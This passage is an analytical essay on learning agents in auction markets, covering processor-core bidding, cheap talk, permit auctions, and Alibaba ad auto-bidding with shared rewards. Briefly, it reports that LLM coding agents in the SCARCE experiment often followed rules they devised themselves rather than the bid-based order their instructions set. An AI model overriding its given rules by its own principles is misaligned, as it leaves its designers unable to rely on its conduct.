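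In many of those markets, traders also received a small commission on every sale, typically 5 or 10 cents. At the clearing price one side makes no profit, so the commission gives that side a reason to trade. In later sessions without the commission, prices didn't quite reach the clearing level. Similarly, the 0.5 in the commercial reward gives a network an incentive to trade even when it bids the full priority.

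### Why the four-core price might be too low

Coarse bids are one possible cause. Let $b$ be the bid that all six jobs make, $M$ the number of cores and $s$ the smallest permitted increase. Leaving aside the 0.5 exception, raising the bid pays when

$$5 - b - s > \frac{M}{6}(5 - b), \qquad \text{or} \qquad s < \left(1 - \frac{M}{6}\right)(5 - b).$$

With four cores, this condition fails once the common bid reaches 2 for steps of 1, 4.7 for steps of 0.1, and 4.97 for steps of 0.01. With two cores and steps of 0.1, it fails at about 4.85. This simple model therefore predicts that if agents could bid in small fractions, the price would be close to 5 in both settings, with almost no gap between them. Agents might still fail to learn to make such small improvements, but the gap would then reflect the difficulty of learning.

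Market power could also produce a gap, with bids of any size. Suppose each agent chose its three bids together. With two cores, the other agent has enough jobs to fill both, so an agent that bids too little may get nothing. With four cores, the other agent's three jobs leave one core unused. An agent can bid 0 for everything, get that core for free and earn 5, so it has no reason to bid so high that three cores would earn it less than 5 in total. This rules out bids above about 3.3.

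In *Excess Capacity and Pricing in Bertrand-Edgeworth Markets*, Fonseca and Normann (2013) analyse the reverse case, in which sellers with limited capacity compete for identical buyers. With buyers and sellers swapped, fractional bids allowed and the 0.5 left out, their formula gives an average price of 5 with two cores and 2.5 with four, although one more core is worth 5 in both cases.

People behaved somewhat like this in the laboratory. Fonseca and Normann had two or three sellers compete for 300 simulated buyers, each willing to pay up to 100. The sellers could always supply more than the buyers wanted, so perfect competition would have driven the price down to cost in every market. Average prices instead fell as spare capacity grew, though less steeply than the theory predicts. In one market, two sellers could together supply 450 units to the 300 buyers, the same three-to-two ratio as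 six jobs to four cores.

It is doubtful how far this applies to the processor market. The paper describes six price-setters, presumably one for each slot, and each one's reward formula covers only its own job. Such a price-setter would gain nothing from losing a core to make cores cheaper for the agent's other two jobs. Market power would matter mainly if an agent's three bids tended to move together during training.

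A low price can also come from the learning itself. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) points out that the same shortfall in auction revenue can occur when bidders explore too little, when they manage a limited budget sensibly, or when they have learned to punish rivals for bidding more. Kölle and colleagues describe no fixed budgets, but either of the other two explanations could apply to the four-core price, and an average price curve is not enough to distinguish between them.

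### Slots that refill

The benchmark of 5 comes from a single auction, but in the experiment new jobs kept arriving and losing jobs could bid again. *Sequential Auctions with Randomly Arriving Buyers* (Said, 2010) studies second-price auctions held one after another. Buyers in these auctions bid less than an item is worth to them because they can still bid in later auctions if they lose. The value of that opportunity depends partly on how many buyers are present.

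A job that loses can expect another chance sooner with four cores than with two. If six jobs are always waiting and each core takes a new one every five steps, the average wait is 15 steps with two cores and 7.5 with four. Lower bids might then be reasonable when cores are more plentiful, and the commercial price would reflect a real difference in supply.

Whether this argument works depends on what a slot gives up by winning. A buyer who wants one item leaves the market after buying it, losing the chance of a better deal later. If a slot refills at once with an identical job, its future auctions are the same whether it wins or loses, so it gains nothing by waiting. If the slot stays occupied while its job runs, winning means missing five steps of auctions. Those missed chances are worth more when there are four cores, but little if the price is already close to 5.

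Slow refilling would matter more. Each type of job in this environment has a set probability of appearing, but the values are given only in the paper's code repository. If slots often stood empty, there would sometimes be fewer waiting jobs than free cores, and the clearing price would then be zero. This would presumably happen more often with four cores than with two, so the average clearing price would be lower with four, as Kölle and colleagues' reading requires. If slots refill immediately, an extra core always finishes another job worth 5, and the objection stands.

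The timing of the auctions also matters. The calculation of incentives assumes that cores come free together, and those that start together do, because every job takes five steps. If cores came free one at a time while six jobs waited, a job that bid the same as the others would win one time in six with either number of cores. Ignoring later chances, the commercial reward would then favour raising bids to 5 in both settings, which isn't what happened. Counting the jobs waiting each time a core came free would help settle which account is right.

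### Later computing markets

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the two-core and four-core experiment. Recent work on similar markets addresses other questions. *Bring Your Own Objective* (2026) proposes a datacentre market called DMart, in which learning agents bid based on factors such as how much work they have left. It uses a second-price auction, so if six identical jobs each bid 5, the winners would pay 5 whether there were two cores or four. The paper does not claim that prices will settle under every kind of learning, because agents that adjust too fast could keep reacting to price changes that their own bids caused. DMart limits how often agents can change their policies and smooths the prices they learn from.

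The closest recent experiment, Kumar, Abebe and colleagues' *SCARCE* (2026), uses language models as coding agents. The agents have private deadlines and share one machine for running programs and tests. They bid for time on it from a limited budget of credits, exchange private messages, and then vote on the order. The instructions make bids the main basis for the order, but the agents often developed their own rules. One agent had the higher bid, 300 credits, but gave up first place to a rival because it had adopted a principle of protecting agents close to their deadlines. Agents with larger starting budgets won early but not later.

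Bids in SCARCE have a cost because credits run out, but the order in which agents use the machine also depends on promises, reputation and earlier deals. Kumar and colleagues examined more than 1,500 records of agents' behaviour, from eight models, to see how such arrangements form. They varied budgets, deadlines and the number of agents, but the agents always shared a single machine, so the results don't show whether bids would fall if there were two.

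## Bids that report priority and prices that report scarcity

When an agent loses nothing by raising its bid up to the job's priority, as under the non-commercial reward, the bids can still show which jobs matter most, which may be all a scheduler needs. A single bid doesn't show how many jobs are competing for a core, but that can often be inferred from the losing bids.

### Three priorities on two cores

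In the experiment with identical jobs, a bid of 5 might have reflected either the priority or the cap. A further experiment by Kölle and colleagues separates the two. Six jobs again competed for two cores, but priorities of 2, 4 and 8 were now equally common, and any job could bid up to 8. The results are published as curves averaged over ten runs, without exact figures.

Under both rewards, prices dropped at the start of training, then rose and separated as the networks learned to outbid one another. Priority-8 jobs ended up with the highest prices and priority-2 jobs with the lowest. Under the non-commercial reward, the two lower types bid up to their own priorities but did not continue towards 8, so the cap alone can't explain the prices. The penalty for overbidding, which had no effect when all jobs were alike, kept their bids from rising further. If a priority-2 job wins with a bid of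 8, its network receives −6 instead of 2.

Commercial prices followed the same order but were closer together. Under the commercial reward, a network bidding for a job of priority 8 receives 3 if it wins with a bid of 5, but only 0.5 if it wins with a bid of 8. Since 5 is more than a network can sensibly bid for a job of priority 4, the network bidding for the priority 8 job has little reason to go higher unless another job of priority 8 is competing. Under the non-commercial reward, it receives 8 with either winning bid.

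Kölle and colleagues also measured how long jobs took by dividing each job's total time in the system by its running time, so a result of 1 means the job never waited. Under both rewards, jobs finished sooner as their prices rose. The most urgent jobs finished faster under the non-commercial reward, and the differences between job types appeared earlier in training. Kölle and colleagues attribute the slower, weaker change under the commercial reward to its narrower range of prices.

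The range matters even though the auctioneer looks only at which bid is highest, probably in part because networks vary their bids during training. A job that usually bids 5 will sometimes lose to one that usually bids 4, but a job that usually bids 8 rarely will. A larger offer also gives an agent that is already using a core more reason to give it up.

### Is the non-commercial reward faulty?

In these results, the non-commercial reward led to better scheduling even though it doesn't account for scarcity. High bids also waste nothing in this market, because payments only move reward from one agent to another. If the designer wants urgent jobs to run first and has no other use for the prices, the non-commercial reward is the better specified of the two.

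That seems right, at least for this mix of jobs. Kölle and colleagues compared waiting times by job type, not the total value of the jobs finished, so the evidence doesn't establish a general advantage. With only two cores, running some jobs sooner usually means running others later. But a scheduler that values a job at 8 should accept that trade, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the commercial reward was better at deciding which job to run.

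The same prices become a problem when somebody uses them for a different decision, because a job's priority doesn't depend on the number of cores. Kölle and colleagues ran this experiment only with two cores, so it doesn't directly show how either set of prices would respond to a change in supply. For truthful bids, though, we can work out the response with simple arithmetic.

### Finding scarcity in the losing bids

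Suppose six jobs are waiting, with priorities 8, 8, 4, 4, 2 and 2, and each bids its priority. The bids stay the same however many cores there are.

| Cores | Winning bids | Bid of a job with priority 8 | Average winning bid | Highest losing bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 8, 8 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 8, 8, 4 | 8 | 6.67 | 4 |
| 4 | 8, 8, 4, 4 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 5 | 8, 8, 4, 4, 2 | 8 | 5.20 | 2 |
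| 6 | 8, 8, 4, 4, 2, 2 | 8 | 4.67 | 0 (nobody loses) |

The highest losing bid falls from 4 with two cores to 2 with four and 0 with six. As in the market with four buyers, it always equals the value of one more core. Scarcity can therefore be worked out from truthful bids, but only by comparing the whole set of bids with the number of cores.

The average winning bid is a poor guide to the value of extra supply. It falls as cores are added because less valuable jobs begin to win. With four cores the average is 6, although a fifth core would add only 2. With six cores it is still 4.67, although a seventh would sit idle.

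In *Pricing the Internet*, MacKie-Mason and Varian (1993) proposed a market that separates bids from prices in this way. Each packet would carry a bid, and a congested network would admit the packets with the highest bids. Senders of admitted packets would pay the highest rejected bid instead of their own, and nothing when there was room for every packet. They contrasted this with first-class post, which costs more than second-class even when second-class travels just as fast.

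A processor market could add the same calculation to the non-commercial reward. The auctioneer would sort the bids, fill the cores and publish the first bid it rejected. It need not charge anyone that amount, so the calculation would not change the rewards that produced the bids. In principle, the designer could then have both faster service for urgent jobs and a price that moves with supply.

However, the calculation relies on the losing bids, for which the experiment provides the least evidence. The published price curves include only accepted offers, and a network whose job seldom wins has few rewards to learn from. The non-commercial reward also pushes a bid up to the job's priority only if the final increase helps it win. For example, a single job of priority 4 might be waiting alongside jobs of priority 8 and 2. It loses to the priority-8 jobs and beats the priority-2 jobs whether it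 bids 3 or 4, so its network may settle on 3. If that job is the first to miss out, the published price will be 3 when another core would be worth 4. Commercial bids would tend to produce larger errors of this kind, since the commercial reward actively encourages networks to bid below the job's priority.

### Who knows the true priority

The non-commercial reward penalises a bid above the job's priority, so the program that calculates the reward needs that priority as an input. This is easy to supply in a simulation, and Kölle and colleagues set the priority themselves for each type of job.

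A designer who knows every job's priority could sort the jobs by priority and do without bids. Bids add something only if the market lacks information that the trainer had. For instance, a company might train its bidding agents on jobs whose priorities it knows, freeze them, and then let each one bid on new jobs that only it can observe. The agents would keep bidding roughly what the jobs were worth, provided that nobody retrained them with a different reward. This might work inside one company, but it is much less promising where the agents belong to customers who each want their own jobs to finish first.

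The commercial formula also includes the priority, but there the job's owner can subtract the payment from the gain. An owner who pays 3 for a core and gains 8 from the finished job is better off by 5, and only the payment has to be visible to the market.

The penalty can't reliably deter overbidding if the market relies on owners to report their own priorities. An owner with a job worth 2 can declare it to be worth 8 and then bid 8, and the formula will register no overbidding. MacKie-Mason and Varian raised the same problem for internet traffic, asking what would stop people from giving their e-mail the highest priority if doing so were free. They doubted that a central authority could enforce its own ranking, because it is difficult to determine what a stream of data contains.

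Systems that serve AI agents now face a version of this problem. *Ask the Tool, Don't Guess* (2026) proposes that such a system read progress reports from the tools its customers' agents use. Customers control the content that produces these reports, so they can lie. The paper also proposes a credit system that makes lying expensive but not impossible.

### Free bids as cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk when sending it doesn't lower the sender's payoff or commit the sender to anything. Garrido-Merchán points out that multi-agent reinforcement learning is full of cheap talk, usually under other names, and contrasts it with signalling, in which a message is credible because sending it does lower the sender's payoff. A bid is close to cheap talk if its size affects the bidder's reward only by helping the bidder win.

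The standard analysis is Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). An informed sender sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. Crawford and Sobel showed that when the two want somewhat different things, the sender reveals only a range in which the truth lies. The closer their interests, the more the message can convey.

A version with numbers, adapted from an example in Wolitzky (2024), *Lecture 4*, shows how quickly the detail disappears. An agent needs some share of a machine, and every share between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The scheduler wants to grant exactly what the agent needs, while the agent wants that amount plus a bias $b$. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between what it wants and what the agent gets. Suppose the agent can report "low" when its need is below a cutoff $t$ and "high" otherwise. The scheduler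 will respond with the average need in the reported range, which is $t/2$ or $(1+t)/2$. For the reports to be believable, an agent right at the cutoff must be indifferent between them, so the share it wants must lie halfway between the two responses:

$$t + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{t}{2} + \frac{1+t}{2}\right), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad t = \frac{1}{2} - 2b.$$

With a bias of 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3. The scheduler can learn only whether the need is above or below 0.3, because any extra detail would tempt some agents to exaggerate. Once the bias reaches 0.25, the cutoff falls to zero and the scheduler learns nothing from the reports.

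The problem is worse when a job competes for a whole core. The scheduler either grants the core or refuses it, and the agent is better off getting it however unimportant the job is. Wolitzky gives this as a case in which no equilibrium is informative, because if any message won the core more often than the others, every agent would send it. A receiver who is free to ignore such messages will do so, but an auctioneer must give the core to the highest bidder. The bids therefore pile up at the cap, as they did in the four-buyer market once the reward left out the payment, and the highest losing bid no longer shows how much another core would be worth.

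Free messages still have some use, because an agent with several jobs may be honest about which is most urgent. It gains nothing by putting the wrong one first. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods who wants a customer to buy either one. The seller can credibly say which is better, and in his example this raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. By the same reasoning, an agent in the processor market could credibly rank its own three jobs, but it could not credibly claim that they matter more than another agent's.

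The other qualification comes from *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026), which replaced the rational sender with a Q-learning program that had 21 possible facts to report. The program's reward favored a somewhat higher action from the receiver than the facts justified, with a bias of 0.1 or 0.2. Its messages never settled down, because it kept learning to exaggerate, the receiver discounted the exaggeration, and the program switched to other messages. Even so, the messages conveyed more than in the best equilibrium of the standard model, and both sides did better.

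This result is of limited use for a market with free bids. Calvano and colleagues assumed that the receiver always knew the program's current policy and could therefore decode each message. They expect messages to convey less if the receiver adapts slowly. An outsider who sees a bid of 6 doesn't know the bidder's current policy, and so can't tell what 6 means that week. Their sender also shared some of the receiver's interests, unlike an agent that always wants the core.

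A penalty for overbidding makes bids more credible than cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats lying freely and being unable to lie as two ends of a continuum, with costly lies in between. The non-commercial reward falls between these ends because it penalizes exaggeration, but applying the penalty requires someone to check the bid against the true priority.

### Who needs to know about scarcity

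The auctioneer needs only a ranking of the jobs. People and programs need to know about scarcity when they decide whether to add capacity, delay a job or take it elsewhere.

In the example above, an operator with four cores who could rent a fifth for 3 per job should decline, because the highest losing bid is 2. An operator who went by the winning bids would rent it and lose 1 on each job. MacKie-Mason and Varian make the same comparison for a full network, where expansion is worthwhile if it costs less than the value of the last packet admitted.

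An agent deciding when to run a job needs to know the price other jobs have set. A job worth 2 should wait if the price is 4 now and usually falls to 0 overnight. If the agent sees only its own bid of 2, it can't tell a busy afternoon from an empty night. MacKie-Mason and Varian expected e-mail to wait in this way, and suggested that a network could send low bidders' traffic by slower routes.

Google has tried this kind of price on its own engineers. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (Stokely, Winget and colleagues, 2025; first published in 2009) describes six auctions in which teams used budgets to trade processors, memory and disk space. The auction program raised the price of any resource with more demand than supply until the excess disappeared, and every winner paid the same price per unit. Prices rose in crowded clusters. Some large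 teams sold their resources there and moved to quieter clusters, while others paid a large premium to stay, presumably because moving would have taken too much engineering work. Google didn't need to know how hard it would be for each team to move. The pattern wasn't due to bids alone, since Google also set higher starting prices in crowded clusters.

The teams' bids became less informative as the teams learned the market. They could see provisional prices before bidding closed, and began to bid close to them. Across the last three auctions, the median gap between a winning bid and the final price shrank from about 0.9% to 0.1%. By then, a typical winning bid revealed little about how much more the team would have paid, but the other teams could still use the price to see where resources were scarce.

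Borg, the system Google uses to run jobs on its clusters, gives priority and scarcity separate roles. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa et al., 2015) explains that each job has a priority, which determines whether it can displace others. Users must also hold quota, an allowance of resources at a given priority, usually for months at a time. High-priority quota costs more, so users can't mark every job urgent for free, and its price varies between datacentres according to Google's capacity plans. Many users still buy more quota than they need as insurance against future shortages.

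## Shared rewards that push prices towards zero

An auctioneer can work out how scarce a resource is from the losing bids only if the losers bid roughly what a unit is worth to them. A shared reward, which bases every agent's reward on the group's total result, removes their reason to do so. Designers choose shared rewards to stop agents from taking things that others need more. These rewards can improve the allocation, but they can also push the price to zero, however scarce the resource is.

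### Why the losing bid falls

Suppose two buyers compete for one unit in a second-price auction. The unit is worth $v_H$ to the winner, and the loser bids $b_L$. If both agents receive the group's profit, each gets

$$R = v_H - b_L.$$

With an individual reward, the loser gets zero whether it bids 1 or 5. With the shared reward, cutting a losing bid by 1 increases both agents' rewards by 1, so the best losing bid is zero.

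The same happens with more units. If $m$ units are on sale and every winner pays the first rejected bid $b$, the team earns the winners' total value minus $m \times b$. The agent that bids $b$ gets no unit, so lowering its bid loses the team nothing and saves it $m$ times the reduction. The table shows the result for the market with four buyers, who value a unit at 8, 6, 4 and 2.

| Units on sale | Price, truthful bids | Team profit, truthful bids | Price, shared reward | Team profit, shared reward |
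|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 14 |
| 3 | 2 | 12 | 0 | 18 |
| 4 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The buyers with the highest values still get the units, because that earns the team the most. But the price is zero at every level of supply, so it doesn't show how scarce the units are. Sorting the bids doesn't show this either, because every losing bid is zero and a winner needs to bid only slightly more.

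This assumes the agents know who should win. If values change and each agent sees only its own, the team needs some way to compare them. All four buyers could bid a hundredth of their value. The price would then be 0.06, 0.04 or 0.02, which still follows scarcity. An outsider would need to know the scale to use this price, and the team gains by shrinking the scale further until it reaches the smallest step the market allows.

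The derivation also assumes that the payment leaves the group. If the group's total includes the seller's income, the payment cancels out, and the agents have no reason to prefer a low price to a high one.

### Pollution permits under three rewards

*The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper, 2025) simulates two oil refineries that need a permit for each ton of greenhouse gas they emit. A regulator sells 15,000 permits a day through five second-price auctions of 3,000 permits each. The refineries earn 20 cents per litre of fuel before paying for permits, and Refinery 2 emits twice as much as Refinery 1 for the same output. Without a limit they would emit 302,664 tons a day, so permits are very scarce.

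As a baseline, Ng and colleagues made each refinery bid the full extra profit that the next 3,000 permits would bring it. These greedy bids raised $11.2 million, or about $747 per permit. The researchers then replaced the greedy bidders with two Q-learning agents. Each agent could see how many permits both refineries held and chose among 170 bids from zero to $8.4 million. Ng and colleagues trained the pair under three rewards, keeping the random seed and all other settings the same. In every version, the winner of an auction received what the permits were worth to it minus the loser's bid.

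| Reward | What the loser of an auction received | Average price per permit |
|---|---|---|
| Individual profit | Nothing | About $100 |
| Joint profit | The same as the winner | Zero |
| Zero-sum | The winner's profit with a minus sign | Around $550 |

Under joint profit, the price fell to zero, as the derivation predicts. In the run whose bids Ng and colleagues published, the losing refinery bid zero in each of the five auctions. Refinery 1 took 9,000 permits and Refinery 2 took 6,000, and together they earned $19.49 million. No other division into blocks of 3,000 would have earned more under the paper's emission formula.

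However, the greedy bidders had reached the same division. The agents rewarded for individual profit must have come close to it too, because their profits of about $9 million each and their payments of about $1.5 million add up to roughly the same total. So the shared reward didn't noticeably improve the allocation in this simulation. It mostly let the refineries keep money that would have gone to the regulator, by pushing the price towards zero.

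The agents learned the zero-price policy without communicating, just by observing each other's permit holdings, as Ng and colleagues stress. They call the policy collusive, but the reward formula gave the agents a common interest that they did not have to discover, so they behaved more like two branches of one company than like rivals who had stopped competing.

The zero-sum agents bid more than the permits were worth to them. In the published run, Refinery 1 already held 6,000 permits when both agents bid $1.9 million for a block worth $1.0 million to Refinery 1. It won on a random tie-break and lost $0.9 million. If it had bid $1.8 million, Refinery 2 would have won and made $4.3 million, so Refinery 1's reward would have been minus $4.3 million.

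A single auction with this reward has a simple solution. Let the block be worth $v_1$ to one agent and $v_2$ to the other, and let both bid $b$. An agent with value $v_1$ gets $v_1 - b$ if it wins and $b - v_2$ if it loses. It is indifferent when these are equal, which gives

$$b = \frac{v_1 + v_2}{2}.$$

The last auction of the day is the best test of this formula because no later auction complicates it. In the published run, the last block was worth $0.6 million to Refinery 1 and $6.1 million to Refinery 2. The average of these values is $3.35 million, and both agents bid $3.4 million. Unlike a clearing price, such a price depends on the winner's value as much as the loser's.

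The zero-sum market also allocated permits poorly, although its prices alone might have made it look the healthiest of the three. Refinery 1 won every permit in that run and produced 62.2 million litres of fuel, while the joint-profit agents produced 97.4 million litres with the same number of permits.

### What a permit was worth

None of these prices, including the greedy one, is automatically right. Greedy bidders paid $6.1 million for the first block of permits and $0.9 million for the last, or about $2,030 and $300 per permit, although the permits were identical. The first block cost so much because Refinery 2 bid as if it would never get another chance to buy, yet it won the next two auctions. The average price of $747 reflects both the scarcity of permits and this shortsightedness.

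The emission formula gives a better benchmark. When Refinery 1 has 9,000 permits and Refinery 2 has 6,000, another block of 3,000 would be worth about $310 per permit to Refinery 2. The last block Refinery 1 bought was worth about $330 per permit to it. If the regulator sold all the blocks at one price, any price between the two would clear the market. The $100 price is well below that range, and the $550 and $747 prices are well above it.

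The errors matter for a regulator deciding how many permits to issue. Ng and colleagues put the damage from a ton of emissions at $190. If another permit is worth about $310 to a refinery, issuing more permits would do more good than harm. A regulator who saw a price of $100 would conclude that it should issue fewer, and one who saw a price of zero would conclude that the refineries had all the permits they could use. With either of the two high prices, the regulator would be right to issue more permits but would overestimate the gain.

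The $100 price came from agents that each pursued their own profit. Tacit collusion is one possible explanation, since individually rewarded learners can also end up with low prices. In *Auctions Between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2021), the average price settled at about 0.27, although the losing bidder valued the item at 0.5.

Ng and colleagues kept the cap at 15,000 permits throughout, so their simulation shows that changing the reward can move the price from zero to $550 while scarcity stays fixed. They didn't test how any of the three prices would respond to a tighter cap, although the derivation implies that the joint-profit price would stay at zero.

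### Low bids that save a budget

A shared reward can lower prices even if it leaves out payments. Wen, Xu and colleagues found this in *A Cooperative-Competitive Multi-Agent Framework for Auto-bidding in Online Advertising* (2021), a study for the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba. Advertisers there give an automatic bidding agent a budget and a goal, such as getting the most clicks possible. The agent then bids in second-price auctions for impressions, which are single chances to show an advertisement to a user.

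In this study, an agent's reward for winning was the value of the impression, with nothing subtracted for the price. Payments only reduced the agent's budget, and an agent with no budget left could bid only zero. Only the budget limits bids under this reward. Jin, Song and colleagues (2018) note in *Real-Time Bidding with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Display Advertising*, an earlier study of Alibaba's Taobao marketplace, that with unlimited budgets "each merchant will adjust bid price to the highest number".

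Wen and colleagues compared agents rewarded only for the value they won themselves with agents rewarded for the group's total. A small example shows why the group reward favours low bids. Agents A and B each have a budget of 6. The first impression is worth 8 to A and 6 to B, and the second is worth 8 to A and 2 to B. If both bid 6 for the first and A wins it, A has nothing left, so B gets the second and the group's total is 10. If B bids zero for the first, A keeps its budget and can win both, for a total of 16.

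B's losing bid lowers the total because it uses up A's budget. If A had a budget of 100, B's bid would not affect the total, and the shared reward would not determine the price. In the permit simulation, by contrast, the losing bid is a direct cost to the team even when money is unlimited.

Wen and colleagues compared the two rewards in a simple setting by training two agents with randomly drawn impression values and dividing the total budget between them in three ways. At one level of total budget, the agents with individual rewards won impressions worth a combined 56 to 58, and those with the shared reward won 64 under every division. The platform's revenue fell from 69–85 with individual rewards to 26–30 with the shared reward. Wen and colleagues attribute the fall to agents learning to bid low to save budget.

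The shared reward improved allocation by weakening the advantage of a large budget. Under individual rewards, an agent with 70% of the total budget won about twice as much value as the other, because it could afford to outbid its rival even for impressions the rival valued more. Under the shared reward, impressions mostly went to the agent that valued them more. This left some advertisers worse off, which matters to a platform whose advertisers are separate customers.

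### Paying agents for a share of the total

Wen and colleagues wanted to keep the better allocation without losing so much revenue. They therefore gave each agent a share of the group's total that grew with its bid:

$$r_i = \frac{e^{b_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{b_j/\tau}} \times \text{total value}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly each agent's share depends on its bid. If two agents bid 3 and 1, a temperature of 4 gives them 62% and 38% of the total. A temperature of 0.5 gives the higher bidder 98%, which is close to an individual reward. At very high temperatures the agents get nearly equal shares.

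With two agents, we can work out when the one with the lower value will let the other win. Call the values $v_1$ and $v_2$, with $v_1$ the larger, and let $D$ be the distance between the lowest and highest permitted bids. If the second agent bids just under the first, it receives about half of $v_1$. If it wins instead, it receives at most $v_2/(1+e^{-D/\tau})$. So it steps back when

$$\frac{v_1}{2} \ge \frac{v_2}{1 + e^{-D/\tau}}.$$

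In the main experiments, bids ran from 0 to 5 and the temperature was 4. At those settings an agent steps back if its value is less than about 64% of its rival's. (Solving the inequality for $\tau$ gives the reciprocal of the threshold printed in the paper's theorem, which looks like a slip.)

When the second agent steps back, it does best by bidding just under the first, not by bidding low. The first can always increase its share by bidding more, so in a single auction without budgets, both bids would rise to the cap. The mixed reward therefore pushes bids towards the cap instead of towards zero, and relies on budgets to keep them between the two.

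Wen and colleagues tested several temperatures on Alibaba's auction records, with advertisers who had unequal budgets. They measured value as a normalised total of the clicks, purchases and additions to shopping carts that the advertisers won.

| Reward | Value won by advertisers | Platform's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 99.6 | 79.3 |
| Mixed, temperature 2 | 101.2 | 74.8 |
| Fully shared | 101.9 | 57.5 |

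The mixed reward kept most of the gain in value and gave up far less revenue.

### Bar agents

To raise revenue further, Wen and colleagues gave each bidding agent an opponent during training, called a bar agent, which sets a minimum bid for that bidder alone. If the bidder bids below this bar, neither agent receives a reward for the auction. If it bids at or above the bar, the bidder receives its usual reward and the bar agent receives the price paid in the auction. The bar agent therefore learns to set the bar as high as it can without the bidder falling short.

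A bar affects only the rewards during training. Unlike a reserve price, the minimum a seller will accept, it never blocks a sale. Wen and colleagues remove the bar agents after training, but the bidders keep the behavior they learned.

They compared learned bars with fixed bars and with no bar, using the mixed reward and larger budgets than before.

| Bar during training | Value won by advertisers | Platform's revenue |
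|---|---|---|
| None | 104.0 | 99.6 |
| Fixed at 1 | 104.5 | 114.3 |
| Fixed at 4 | 99.3 | 164.9 |
| Learned | 103.9 | 134.6 |

A high fixed bar raised the most revenue but made the allocation worse, presumably because agents had to bid 4 even for impressions of little use to them. The learned bars increased revenue by about 35% compared with no bar, with almost no change in value. In an episode that Wen and colleagues examined closely, each bar rose and fell with its bidder's bids.

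The next table compares the complete design (the mixed reward with bar agents) to the two simpler rewards. The live test ran on 1% of Taobao's display advertising traffic for five days in early 2021, and its figures are relative to the individual reward.

| Test and measure | Individual reward | Shared reward | Mixed reward with bar agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past auctions, equal budgets: value | 104.1 | 104.3 | 105.3 |
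| Past auctions, equal budgets: revenue | 86.8 | 66.9 | 80.6 |
| Past auctions, unequal budgets: value | 99.6 | 103.0 | 103.4 |
| Past auctions, unequal budgets: revenue | 85.0 | 52.9 | 69.0 |
| Live test: value | 100 | Not tested | 104.6 |
| Live test: revenue | 100 | Not tested | 96.1 |

With equal budgets, the shared reward cut revenue by 23% and changed value by only 0.2, much less than the variation between the three training runs. With unequal budgets, revenue fell by 38% and value rose by 3.4%. So the case for sharing rewards seems to depend on how unequal the budgets are. The live result is more encouraging, since all three groups of advertisers gained about 5% while the platform lost about 4% of its revenue, but it doesn't separate the effect of the mixed reward from that of the bar agents.

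Bar agents raise prices without making them better measures of scarcity. A bar agent earns the price paid, so it has nearly the same aim as the single seller in the market with four buyers, who charged 6 even when units were left over. It sets the bar using the bidder's remaining budget, the value of the impression and the time left, none of which shows how many impressions are available. Wen and colleagues varied budgets and rewards but didn't test how prices changed with the number of impressions.

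Revenue is also only a rough guide to what the agents have learned, because low payments can come from poor bidding as well as from teamwork. On the same auction records, bids that advertisers had set by hand produced a value of only 64.5 and revenue of 16.9, far below the shared reward's revenue of 66.9.

Adding a shared reward doesn't always make prices fall further. Rawat describes an Alibaba search-advertising system from 2018 that rewarded each agent for its own purchases plus the group's total. In a live test with a thousand competing advertisers, it raised purchases per unit of cost by 13.01% over the usual bidding method, compared with 6.29% for agents trained only on their own results. The price per click fell by 0.74% with the shared term and by 3.36% without it. An agent that is also rewarded for its own purchases still has a reason to outbid the others, which may be why prices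 fell so little with the shared term.

### Teams that face outside bidders

A team rarely includes every bidder. Suppose one unit is on sale, two buyers who value it at 8 and 6 share a reward, and two others who value it at 4 and 2 bid truthfully for themselves. The buyer who values it at 6 drops out, and the price falls from 6 to 4. The price now reflects only the outsiders' demand and leaves out the team's own unmet demand.

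Such teams exist in online advertising. *The Power of Media Agencies in Ad Auctions* (Romano, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2022) studies agencies that bid for several competing advertisers in the same auction. In its model, the agency knows how much each client values a click and sets all the clients' bids, under the constraint that no client would do better by leaving and bidding alone.

*On the Coordination of Value-Maximizing Bidders* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simple rule for such a group, in which only the member with the highest value bids in each second-price auction and the others bid zero. The members want as much value as possible, provided that over time they get at least a dollar of value for each dollar spent. They can overpay in one auction if they save in another, so they bid more than an item is worth to them.

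Coordination saves money whenever the group's second-highest value exceeds the highest outside bid, because the member with that value no longer pushes up the price. It loses money when the group overbids and wins against an outside bid higher than any member's value. Guan and colleagues proved that members with similar values are better off coordinating, whatever overbidding method they use, as long as the average saving is at least as large as the average loss from always winning. If four members and one outsider draw values evenly between 0 and 1, the average saving is 0.2 per auction and the average loss is about 0.03.

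When this condition holds, members that use a common family of learning methods eventually make arbitrarily high bids. Bidding high doesn't raise the price they pay, because outsiders set it. Neither the winning bids nor the losing bids of zero carry information about the members' values.

The payments in Guan and colleagues' simulations confirm this. Subtracting the members' profit from the value they won gives the group's average payment per auction, which can be compared with the average outside bid.

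| Members of the group | Payment, separate bidding | Payment, coordinated bidding | Average outside bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, similar values | 0.654 | 0.446 | 0.450 |
| 3, similar values | 0.761 | 0.595 | 0.600 |
| 4, similar values | 0.851 | 0.498 | 0.500 |
| 2, different values | 0.666 | 0.499 | 0.500 |
| 3, different values | 0.633 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 5, different values | 0.876 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

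In all six settings, the coordinated group won nearly every auction and paid almost exactly the average outside bid. The value it won also rose, but usually by less than 5%.

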